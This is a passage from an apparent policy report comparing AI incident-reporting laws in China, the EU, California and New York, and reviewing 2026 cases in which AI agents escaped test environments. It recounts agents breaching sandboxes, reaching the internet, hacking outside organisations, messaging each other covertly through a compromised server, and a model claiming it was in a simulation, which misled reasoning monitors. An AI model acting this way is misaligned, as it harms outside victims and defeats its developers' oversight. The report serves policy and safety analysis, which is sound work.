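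Loss of control has so far appeared mainly in speeches and guidance. The 2025 version of TC260's framework added preventing it as a principle, and Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about it alongside the Party's continued focus on content. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity risked "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In September, TC260 released a third version of its framework (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*). As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have published a national emergency plan for AI or held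 a public national exercise.

The cyber rules change companies' incentives somewhat. A company that prepared properly, reported the incident and limited the damage may receive a smaller penalty or none, which reduces what it loses by disclosing (*B* in the earlier formula). If a late, incomplete or false report causes significant harm, the penalties are heavier, which raises *F*. However, the leniency is discretionary, so a company cannot count on it when deciding whether to report. The heavier penalties apply only when there is significant harm, so they do little to deter a company from hiding a near miss.

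The reporting route for AI incidents is better than the one for mining accidents because an ordinary company reports directly to the province, bypassing county and city officials who might want to protect it. But a province may also want to protect a successful AI company, and the rules do not let Beijing see the first report at the same time as the province, as the hospital network does. Anyone can call a national hotline, but the rules do not protect employees who do.

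The industry ministry's final data plan has weaker penalties than its draft. Global Times' *China introduces four-tier classification for possible data security incidents* (2023) reports that the draft would have penalised individuals as well as organisations for late, false or concealed reports. The final plan still forbids such reports but penalises only companies. The plan's template for final incident reports also bars publication without permission. Companies with the same fault could therefore go unwarned, as others did when Guangdong kept its report on SARS secret.

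The focus on content could make some reports even riskier for companies. A company that reports banned political material from its chatbot admits to a failure in the area regulators watch most closely. It may have little choice but to report, because any user can make the failure public by posting a screenshot. An agent's escape from a test environment, however, may be recorded only in the developer's logs. The AI guide does not mention such an event, and the cyber rules apply only once the agent has damaged a network, a system or data.

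## AI incident reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York

An AI agent that escapes from a test and damages nothing falls outside China's binding rules. It may also fall outside the incident laws of the European Union, California and New York, although legislators wrote those laws specifically for AI. These laws set deadlines and penalties, which is still unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that excludes the US and China, found only three provisions with both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report, two of them from EU law.

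Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 requires them for the largest general-purpose models, which can be used in thousands of different products. A model's developer can meet the Article 55 duty by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, largest general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
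|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Three kinds of actual harm and one kind of deception by a model | Same as California |
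| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, otherwise 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for 24-hour reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
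| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets | Closed to public-records requests | Largely follows California |
| Maximum penalty | Administrative fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Originally August 2, 2026; see below | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

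### Two duties in the European Union

Under Article 73, a provider normally reports to an authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, some providers instead report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This direct reporting, similar to what China introduced for hospitals, bypasses a national authority that might want to protect a local company.

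Article 73 will have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect before the end of 2027, which is later than the original text suggests.

Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it. These companies can send the first notice before they know the cause, because they then update the AI Office every four weeks until they have resolved the incident and send a final report within 60 days after that.

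Incident rules often say that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can report a break-in before it understands what happened without conceding that it broke the law. But this protection covers only the act of reporting. If the report describes a test environment that nobody was monitoring, a regulator can still investigate the lack of monitoring, and a court may still order the company to hand over its logs. The protection therefore lowers the cost of disclosure, *B* in the earlier formula, only a little.

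New York's governor tried to reduce the same fear differently. Berman and Oberfield (2025) explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that a developer can qualify its report by distinguishing what it controlled from what third parties controlled.

### California's high threshold

California requires AI developers to report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer ordinarily has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may learn of the most urgent incidents two weeks after the police do.

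Both deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which must fit one of four descriptions:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
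- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth description could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every available means to finish their task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to prove would be that the event materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

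California agreed that the breach did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This looks like a flaw in the law rather than a misjudged borderline case. Officials can't decide whether an agent deceived anyone, or what its behaviour implies about future catastrophes, without the information that a report is supposed to give them. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

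Even a mandatory report would have required little detail. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the company to report how the agent got out, how long the company took to notice, or whether the harm is continuing.

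The office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it through a records request, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the copies for legislators may have trade secrets removed. SB 53 gives the office no power to take charge of an incident or suspend a model.

The office does not appear to have published how many reports it received in 2026, or whether any led to action. Its first annual summary is due in 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident systems partly on whether they publish records of receiving and handling reports, a criterion California does not yet seem to meet. The reporting threshold is so high that the office could have received no reports, which would be weak evidence of how often AI agents misbehave.

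SB 53 also protects staff responsible for assessing or managing AI risks if they raise safety concerns with regulators or inside the company, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection. That group may exclude a product engineer who spots a strange log entry or a contractor who maintains the servers. In China's mining cases, the truth came from outside the normal reporting chain, which suggests that such people matter.

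### New York's amendments

New York's legislature first passed a tougher law, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It set a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

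Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026. It adopted California's definition of an incident, which sets a high threshold, and cut the maximum penalty to a tenth of the original. It kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which looks much stricter than California's 15 days. Illinois has since passed a law with the same definition of an incident.

New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and people harmed in an incident cannot sue under it (IRMI). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act, unlike most comparable frameworks, has no whistleblower protection of its own.

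### One incident, three clocks

Suppose a Californian developer uses one of its released models as an agent to maintain company software. On March 1, 2027, the agent breaks into a French clinic's network and alters the clinic's dosing records. The next day a patient receives the wrong dose and is seriously injured.

On March 10 an engineer notices unexplained outside connections in the agent's log. On March 14 the company confirms that its agent broke into the clinic, and the clinic mentions the injured patient. The lawyers want to know whether the altered records caused the injury, and on March 20 they conclude that the records did.

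| Regime | What starts the clock | Start | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | The company learns that its model was involved | March 14 | March 19 |
| New York, 72 hours | The company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | March 20 | March 23 |
| California, 15 days | The company discovers a critical safety incident | March 14 or 20 | March 29 or April 4 |

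New York has the shortest time limit of the three in the table, but its report would arrive four days after the EU's because the limit starts later. The New York start date is based on the wording that Berman and Oberfield reported in December 2025. Under such a rule, lawyers can delay the start by continuing to investigate, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they are being careful or stalling.

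California's two dates depend on what counts as discovery. A company could argue that on March 14 it had discovered only a break-in, and that a break-in without injury is not reportable. But if the altered records still put other patients at risk, the 24-hour rule could require a warning by March 15, sooner than any of the dates in the table. Article 73 would probably not apply, because an agent that maintains software is not normally a high-risk system.

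If the engineer misses the log entry, none of these reporting deadlines starts to run, and none of the laws sets a final deadline counted from the incident itself. The clinic would know that someone had changed its records, and EU data protection law would give it 72 hours to report a personal data breach. But, like the Philadelphia police, it might not know that an AI agent was responsible. California and New York both accept incident reports from the public, but this helps only if the victim suspects that AI was involved.

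A developer can therefore have fewer reports to file if it monitors its agents poorly. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a duty to report depends on what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company benefits from looking less closely.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, opens with how the public learned of that year's incidents. The news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, not from any mandatory reporting system.

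Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious incidents and near misses would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its maker, which would help the clinic in the example. They would also have to plan repairs and share the lessons with competitors, and someone would check that the repairs were made. The EU rules do not require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons.

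Companies' main reasons to object to incident reporting are liability, volume and secrecy. Hoefer points out that a frank account of a near miss could help a plaintiff. Kara proposes testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. This resembles the waiver for pilots in US aviation, but it would be harder to arrange across borders. A Californian safe harbour would not bind the European Commission, so a company with customers in both places might still choose not to report.

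The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that not every anomaly, false alarm or near miss should trigger a formal report, and that voluntary channels generally suit milder events better. Volume is a problem, as China's laboratories found during the 2013 bird flu outbreak. But voluntary reporting is hard to judge, because although companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how they use the agreement.

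Arnold and Llerena suggest, as a compromise, that companies report less urgent events periodically and be allowed to combine them. A developer could then send a quarterly summary of the times its agents got past a barrier, and report immediately only when an agent reached someone else's system.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) accepts that companies can under-report incidents for fear of exposing intellectual property. It cites the EU's aviation rules, which require authorities to remove identifying details, as evidence that a legal duty to report can coexist with protection for the person who reports. For AI, the paper recommends broad categories instead of narrative accounts, with enough reports in each category to hide any single company. There may be too few frontier developers for this to work. Broad categories would also omit the detail that another developer needs to fix the same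 fault.

Near-miss reporting seems most workable for a short list of events that can be identified from logs, like the readings that trigger a nuclear alert. A short list would also limit the number of reports.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. Anthropic's models had also entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

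On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

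The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that argument would be weak because neither company had planned a field trial.

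If the exemption does apply, its purpose fits these cases poorly. Exempting research makes sense while experiments stay in the laboratory, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Arnold and Llerena note that developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than in a public release. The exemption would therefore weaken the law most before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

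### No response level at the end of the report

None of these regimes links a report to a response level. The EU grades incidents by severity, but the grade determines only the deadline for the report, not which authority leads or what powers it gains. The Commission can investigate, restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines, but these are enforcement measures and may take months.

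California's 24-hour rule comes closest to supporting an emergency response. Zhang and colleagues think it would let the state respond rapidly, and it does get urgent reports to people who can act. But the law doesn't specify what a police department should do about an AI agent loose in a clinic's network, or whom it should call next.

California could still build that link. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists sorting incident information among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services already runs responses to other disasters. For now, offices in Brussels, New York and California could each have a report about the clinic by April 4 in the example, but no rule would put any of them in charge.

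## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the US response

The French clinic is invented, but AI agents did break into the systems of real organisations during 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such incidents, mostly while they or their partners were testing how well a model could hack. No US law clearly required the companies to report these incidents, so they largely decided whom to tell and when. The incidents therefore show how AI developers behave as first reporters when they have wide discretion.

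### Two months of warning signs at OpenAI

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had detected the intrusion itself but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet. They reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test.

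Agents had been misbehaving inside OpenAI since May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, took these dates from a talk the company gave at a security conference in August:

- May 8: an agent with an impossible task attacks an internal software server. The attack fails, but the agent finds that it can leave files there.
- Later in May: other agents start using the server to leave each other messages.
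- May 26: agents gain indirect access to the internet for the first time.
- June 26: agents gain the power to run commands on the server.
- July 4: the agents' activity overloads the server and causes an outage. OpenAI cancels the compromised passwords, deletes the messages, repairs the flaw and reports it.

On this timeline, agents had some internet access for 39 days before OpenAI intervened, and an outage revealed their activity. Agents that caused less disruption might have continued for longer.

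OpenAI repaired the flaw, but its agents found another one and got into Hugging Face within 12 days. The company seems to have fixed the first flaw without asking why its agents had been looking for flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with entries from July to September, supports this reading. The company at first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security issue, and concluded only later that the models had resorted to improper strategies because their tasks were hard.

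The activity OpenAI found on July 4 would count as a control incident because the agents had compromised the company's own controls. Under a plan that made such incidents a trigger for reporting, OpenAI would have had to file a report before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside the company could have asked whether the tests should continue.

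OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Neither company could have written a complete incident report alone, because Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI held the attacker's logs.

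On August 26 the company published its technical report alongside OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had also let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. Its plans included a more centralised process for responding to incidents.

### Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. On July 23, the company stopped all its cyber tests and began reviewing transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, from 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It identified three incidents on July 24 and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. When it published its account on July 30, it was still trying to reach one of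 the organisations.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. In the most damaging incident, a model got into a company's database and had access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it in the hour or so before the site's security removed it. In the third, a model attacked a company but stopped when it identified its target as real.

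The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without reading it, then found it in a day once it knew from OpenAI's report what to look for. Unlike the operators of Three Mile Island, Anthropic could learn from another company's failure, but only because OpenAI had disclosed it.

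The first search was quick but incomplete, because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the company's incidents too. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

A follow-up letter from U.S. Representative Casar's office had complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier questions, including whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic publicly disclosed a fourth on September 9.

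By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People could not have reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand. One person reading a transcript a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years. A developer that wants to know what its agents have done must use AI, and that AI can be misled.

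Anthropic tested this by running its newer monitors on the three July cases. The monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the harmful software case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Beijing had a similar problem in January 2020, when it relied on Wuhan's own count of COVID-19 cases. A monitor that checks what an agent did, such as opening an internet connection, depends less on the agent's own account.

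Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a monitor. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the company's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the known incidents. They would shorten detection from months to minutes if they worked as well on new kinds of misbehaviour, but tests on known incidents cannot establish whether they do.

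The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. In September it found that the models had tended to misread or disregard evidence that the targets were real, and said it regretted relying on their stated beliefs. It partly attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. Quick disclosure was worth the mistake, because the affected organisations needed to know that someone had been in their systems more urgently than they needed to know why.

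### What outsiders found, and smaller incidents

On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident in one of its own tests. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This suggests that a government tester can cause incidents as well as discover them. The nine runs are not comparable with the six in Anthropic's first search, which covered a much broader mix of tests.

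In September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

Anthropic's report of October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered behaviour that the company considered much less serious than the hacking incidents. Models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on outside servers, and accessed data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. These incidents included the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications.

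It is unclear whether the search of 481 million transcripts had covered these cases and ranked them as minor, or had not covered them. Either way, the false witness statement involved no break-in, so a search for break-ins was a poor way to find it. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Even the date of that notice is slightly uncertain. A police statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives October 7, but Anthropic's report gives October 8, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. The company may have been referring to a meeting with the police on October 8.

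### The delays compared

All dates in the table are in 2026. The developer is the first reporter in every row, and the detection delay runs until the developer found out.

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July, after the 4th | By July 21 | By July 21 | EU's AI Office, date unclear | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | At most 17 days | Unclear |
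| OpenAI: Australian health statistics portal | Unclear | About a month before notice | The government was the victim | About a month after discovery | By late September | Unclear | About a month |
| Google: three companies | May | Probably late July | Unclear | Unclear | By September 19 | Roughly two months or more | Unclear |
| Anthropic: first three hacking incidents | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, for two of three | Unclear | July 30 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
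| Anthropic: fourth hacking incident | January | August | By September 9 | Unclear | September 9 | Six to eight months | At most 39 days |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Unclear | By October 9 | The government was the victim | October 9 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | Police October 7, White House by October 9 | October 9 | 72 days | 9 days |

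In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay before notification was spent detecting the incident. Detection took at least 85 of the 88 days for the earliest of the July incidents, and 72 of the 81 days for the police tip. If the law had required notice within an hour of discovery, the organisations would have been notified three days sooner and the police nine days sooner. If it had required developers to monitor their agents in real time, both could have been notified months sooner.

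In OpenAI's case in Australia, by contrast, the company knew for about a month before it told the government, so a notification deadline would have made a real difference.

All the known notification delays were longer than the one day that the public health target allows. Two of the three days in Anthropic's July delay fell on a weekend, but hospitals report suspected outbreaks on weekends too.

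The table probably understates how often such incidents happen and how long they take to find. It includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and Anthropic has more rows than its competitors partly because it searched and published more. The columns for notice also have gaps, so a plan to shorten these delays will need developers to publish the dates of discovery and of every notice, as they now publish the date of the incident.

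### Concealment, or a failure to notice

The most serious charge against OpenAI concerns its response after one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then sent an email to a general public inbox. A notice sent there could easily go unread.

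OpenAI apologised, saying that it had been waiting to complete its internal investigation and admitting that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic gave nearly the same one for the police tip, which it said it had shared as soon as it completed its technical review. But developers can give early notice when they choose to. In July, Anthropic contacted the victims of its hacking incidents only four days after it started looking, with most of the analysis still to do.

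Google's silence is harder to excuse on the evidence so far. In May, one of its Gemini models got into three companies' websites during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. The news came out in September, so Google must have known by about late July. Bot Mutiny relays Google's defence that the model stopped each time. It is not known whether Google withheld the news only from the public or also from the three companies. This matters because, if Google didn't tell the companies, they could not check what the model had done.

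Whether any of this was concealment depends partly on the law. Concealment means deliberately withholding, delaying or understating a report that is due, and in most of these cases a report was probably not due. No incident so far has clearly met the threshold in California's law, and New York's law does not apply until 2027. Because of this legal gap, a better test is whether the developer knew of the incident, could have told the people affected, and had no good reason to wait.

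By that test, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's hacking incidents were failures to notice, because both companies had logs that they did not read or did not understand in time. OpenAI's handling of the July 4 outage was a failure to escalate, because it knew what its agents had done but treated it as a software fault. The nine-day delay before the police heard of the tip was avoidable, but Anthropic disclosed it unprompted and it did little harm. The month in Australia and Google's silence come closest to concealment, though there is no public proof in either case that the company meant to hide the matter permanently.

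The delay in the AI cases resembles Wuhan more than Babao. Managers at the Babao coal mine knew the death toll and lied about it, whereas most of the delay in the AI cases came from people not knowing what had happened and then being reluctant to speak before everything was clear. Cases like Babao could still exist without appearing in the table, because an agent's misbehaviour may leave only a log entry, unlike a miner's death, which leaves a body and relatives.

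### The Super Intelligence Force

By late September the incidents had become a political problem in Washington. President Donald Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and signed an accord with the leaders of the main AI companies. The accord endorses outside auditors and precautions against unintended actions by models. It is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

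Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

The task force's first action, a response to the visa applications, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility.

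The demand was a clear change in tone, but it was hard to enforce, like the duty to report "immediately" in China's general emergency plan. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The warning had no legal power behind it, so it relied on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House, or on another agency that did have powers. The Federal Trade Commission had raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe AI products days after the accord.

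At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a way for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's rules). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also adopted a charter, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The president's science advisers are to write a report on the risks, including "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

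A single federal reporting route would have some of the advantages of the Coast Guard's National Response Center if it passed each report to the agency that could act on it. OpenAI would not have had to work out where to send its report, at least for an American victim. But the route would only be useful if companies knew which events to report.

### Ten practices and no common severity score

The agencies' voluntary practices, published the day after the meeting, do more to settle that question. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. That describes most of the settings where the 2026 incidents happened.

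NIST, NSA and CISA arrange the ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff who are ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work |
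| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

Several of the detailed recommendations match particular failures. Developers should tell an agent clearly what its task covers and what is off limits. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the instructions did not name the systems the model was allowed to attack. Developers should also limit an agent's connections to an approved list where possible, and keep agents from communicating with each other outside intended channels, as OpenAI's agents did through the server. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. Before 2026, a developer might have considered a mistake in a test's setup harmless because nothing in the test was real.

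The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised contact with outsiders and cases in which an agent exploits a weakness that a person introduced by mistake. The internet connection in Anthropic's tests was such a mistake, so an "operational failure" can still be a control incident.

A developer has several groups to notify about an incident. Those affected need enough information to protect themselves, the government needs to see patterns across companies, and the public needs to know what happened. Hoefer notes that the guidance opens channels to the three agencies for near misses as well as incidents. No rule requires companies to report, however. The guidance also asks for tamper-resistant logs and reports on what went wrong, which would let an investigator check a developer's account later.

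The main thing still missing is a common way to grade severity. The agencies leave scoring to each developer, but warn that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. A developer's own judgement can therefore determine how much of the guidance it should follow.

Two developers could both follow the advice to have a scoring system and still respond differently to OpenAI's outage of July 4. One might give it a low score because no outsider was harmed, and only repair the server. The other might give it a high score because agents had been cooperating for weeks to get around their limits, and stop all similar tests. A scale that counted failed barriers, like the one US nuclear plants use, would lead both towards a high score and a halt to testing, because the agents had already got past the network controls and the monitoring had missed them.

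### From a warning to an offer of leniency

The administration soon reversed course after its earlier threats, according to Eastland's account, which comes from an unnamed official. At a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI developers would report critical incidents. They argued that the usual standards for taking action after a cyber incident might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

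Participants at the same meeting considered how to get operators in banking, energy and the emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These operators would often see an incident before the developer did, as Hugging Face did in July.

*美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of December 7 that the administration plans to send agencies a presidential memorandum. It would tell them to review their policies to limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies would have 12 months to act. Companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent it from happening again.

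Leniency for companies that report incidents is sound in principle, because it makes disclosure less risky without rewarding silence. But it may achieve less with AI agents than in aviation. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. If developers face little legal risk, an agency has little to waive. Developers probably worry more about lost customers, bad publicity and lawsuits, and a regulator's promise not to act does not remove those risks.

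Leniency also does nothing about the long delays in detection. A company cannot report an incident it has not found, and one that expects no penalty for late discovery has slightly less reason to pay for monitoring. Leniency would work better if developers also had to meet a minimum monitoring standard to qualify for it.

As far as is publicly known, by early December the government had not put Michael's reporting system into operation or agreed on severity scores. Companies' existing legal protection was also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly shields firms that follow set procedures when sharing information on cyber threats with the federal government. It lapsed for a time in 2025, and its latest extension runs only to December 11, 2026. If Congress lets it lapse again, companies will lose that protection while agencies are still working out a replacement.

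## Proposals for a national AI incident plan, and one plan worked through

By early December 2026 the US government had a task force, ten voluntary practices and an offer of leniency, but no rule for what response should follow a report about an AI agent. Researchers had been writing about this gap since at least 2024, and several members of Congress had drafted bills that would fill part of it.

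### Where a warning gets lost

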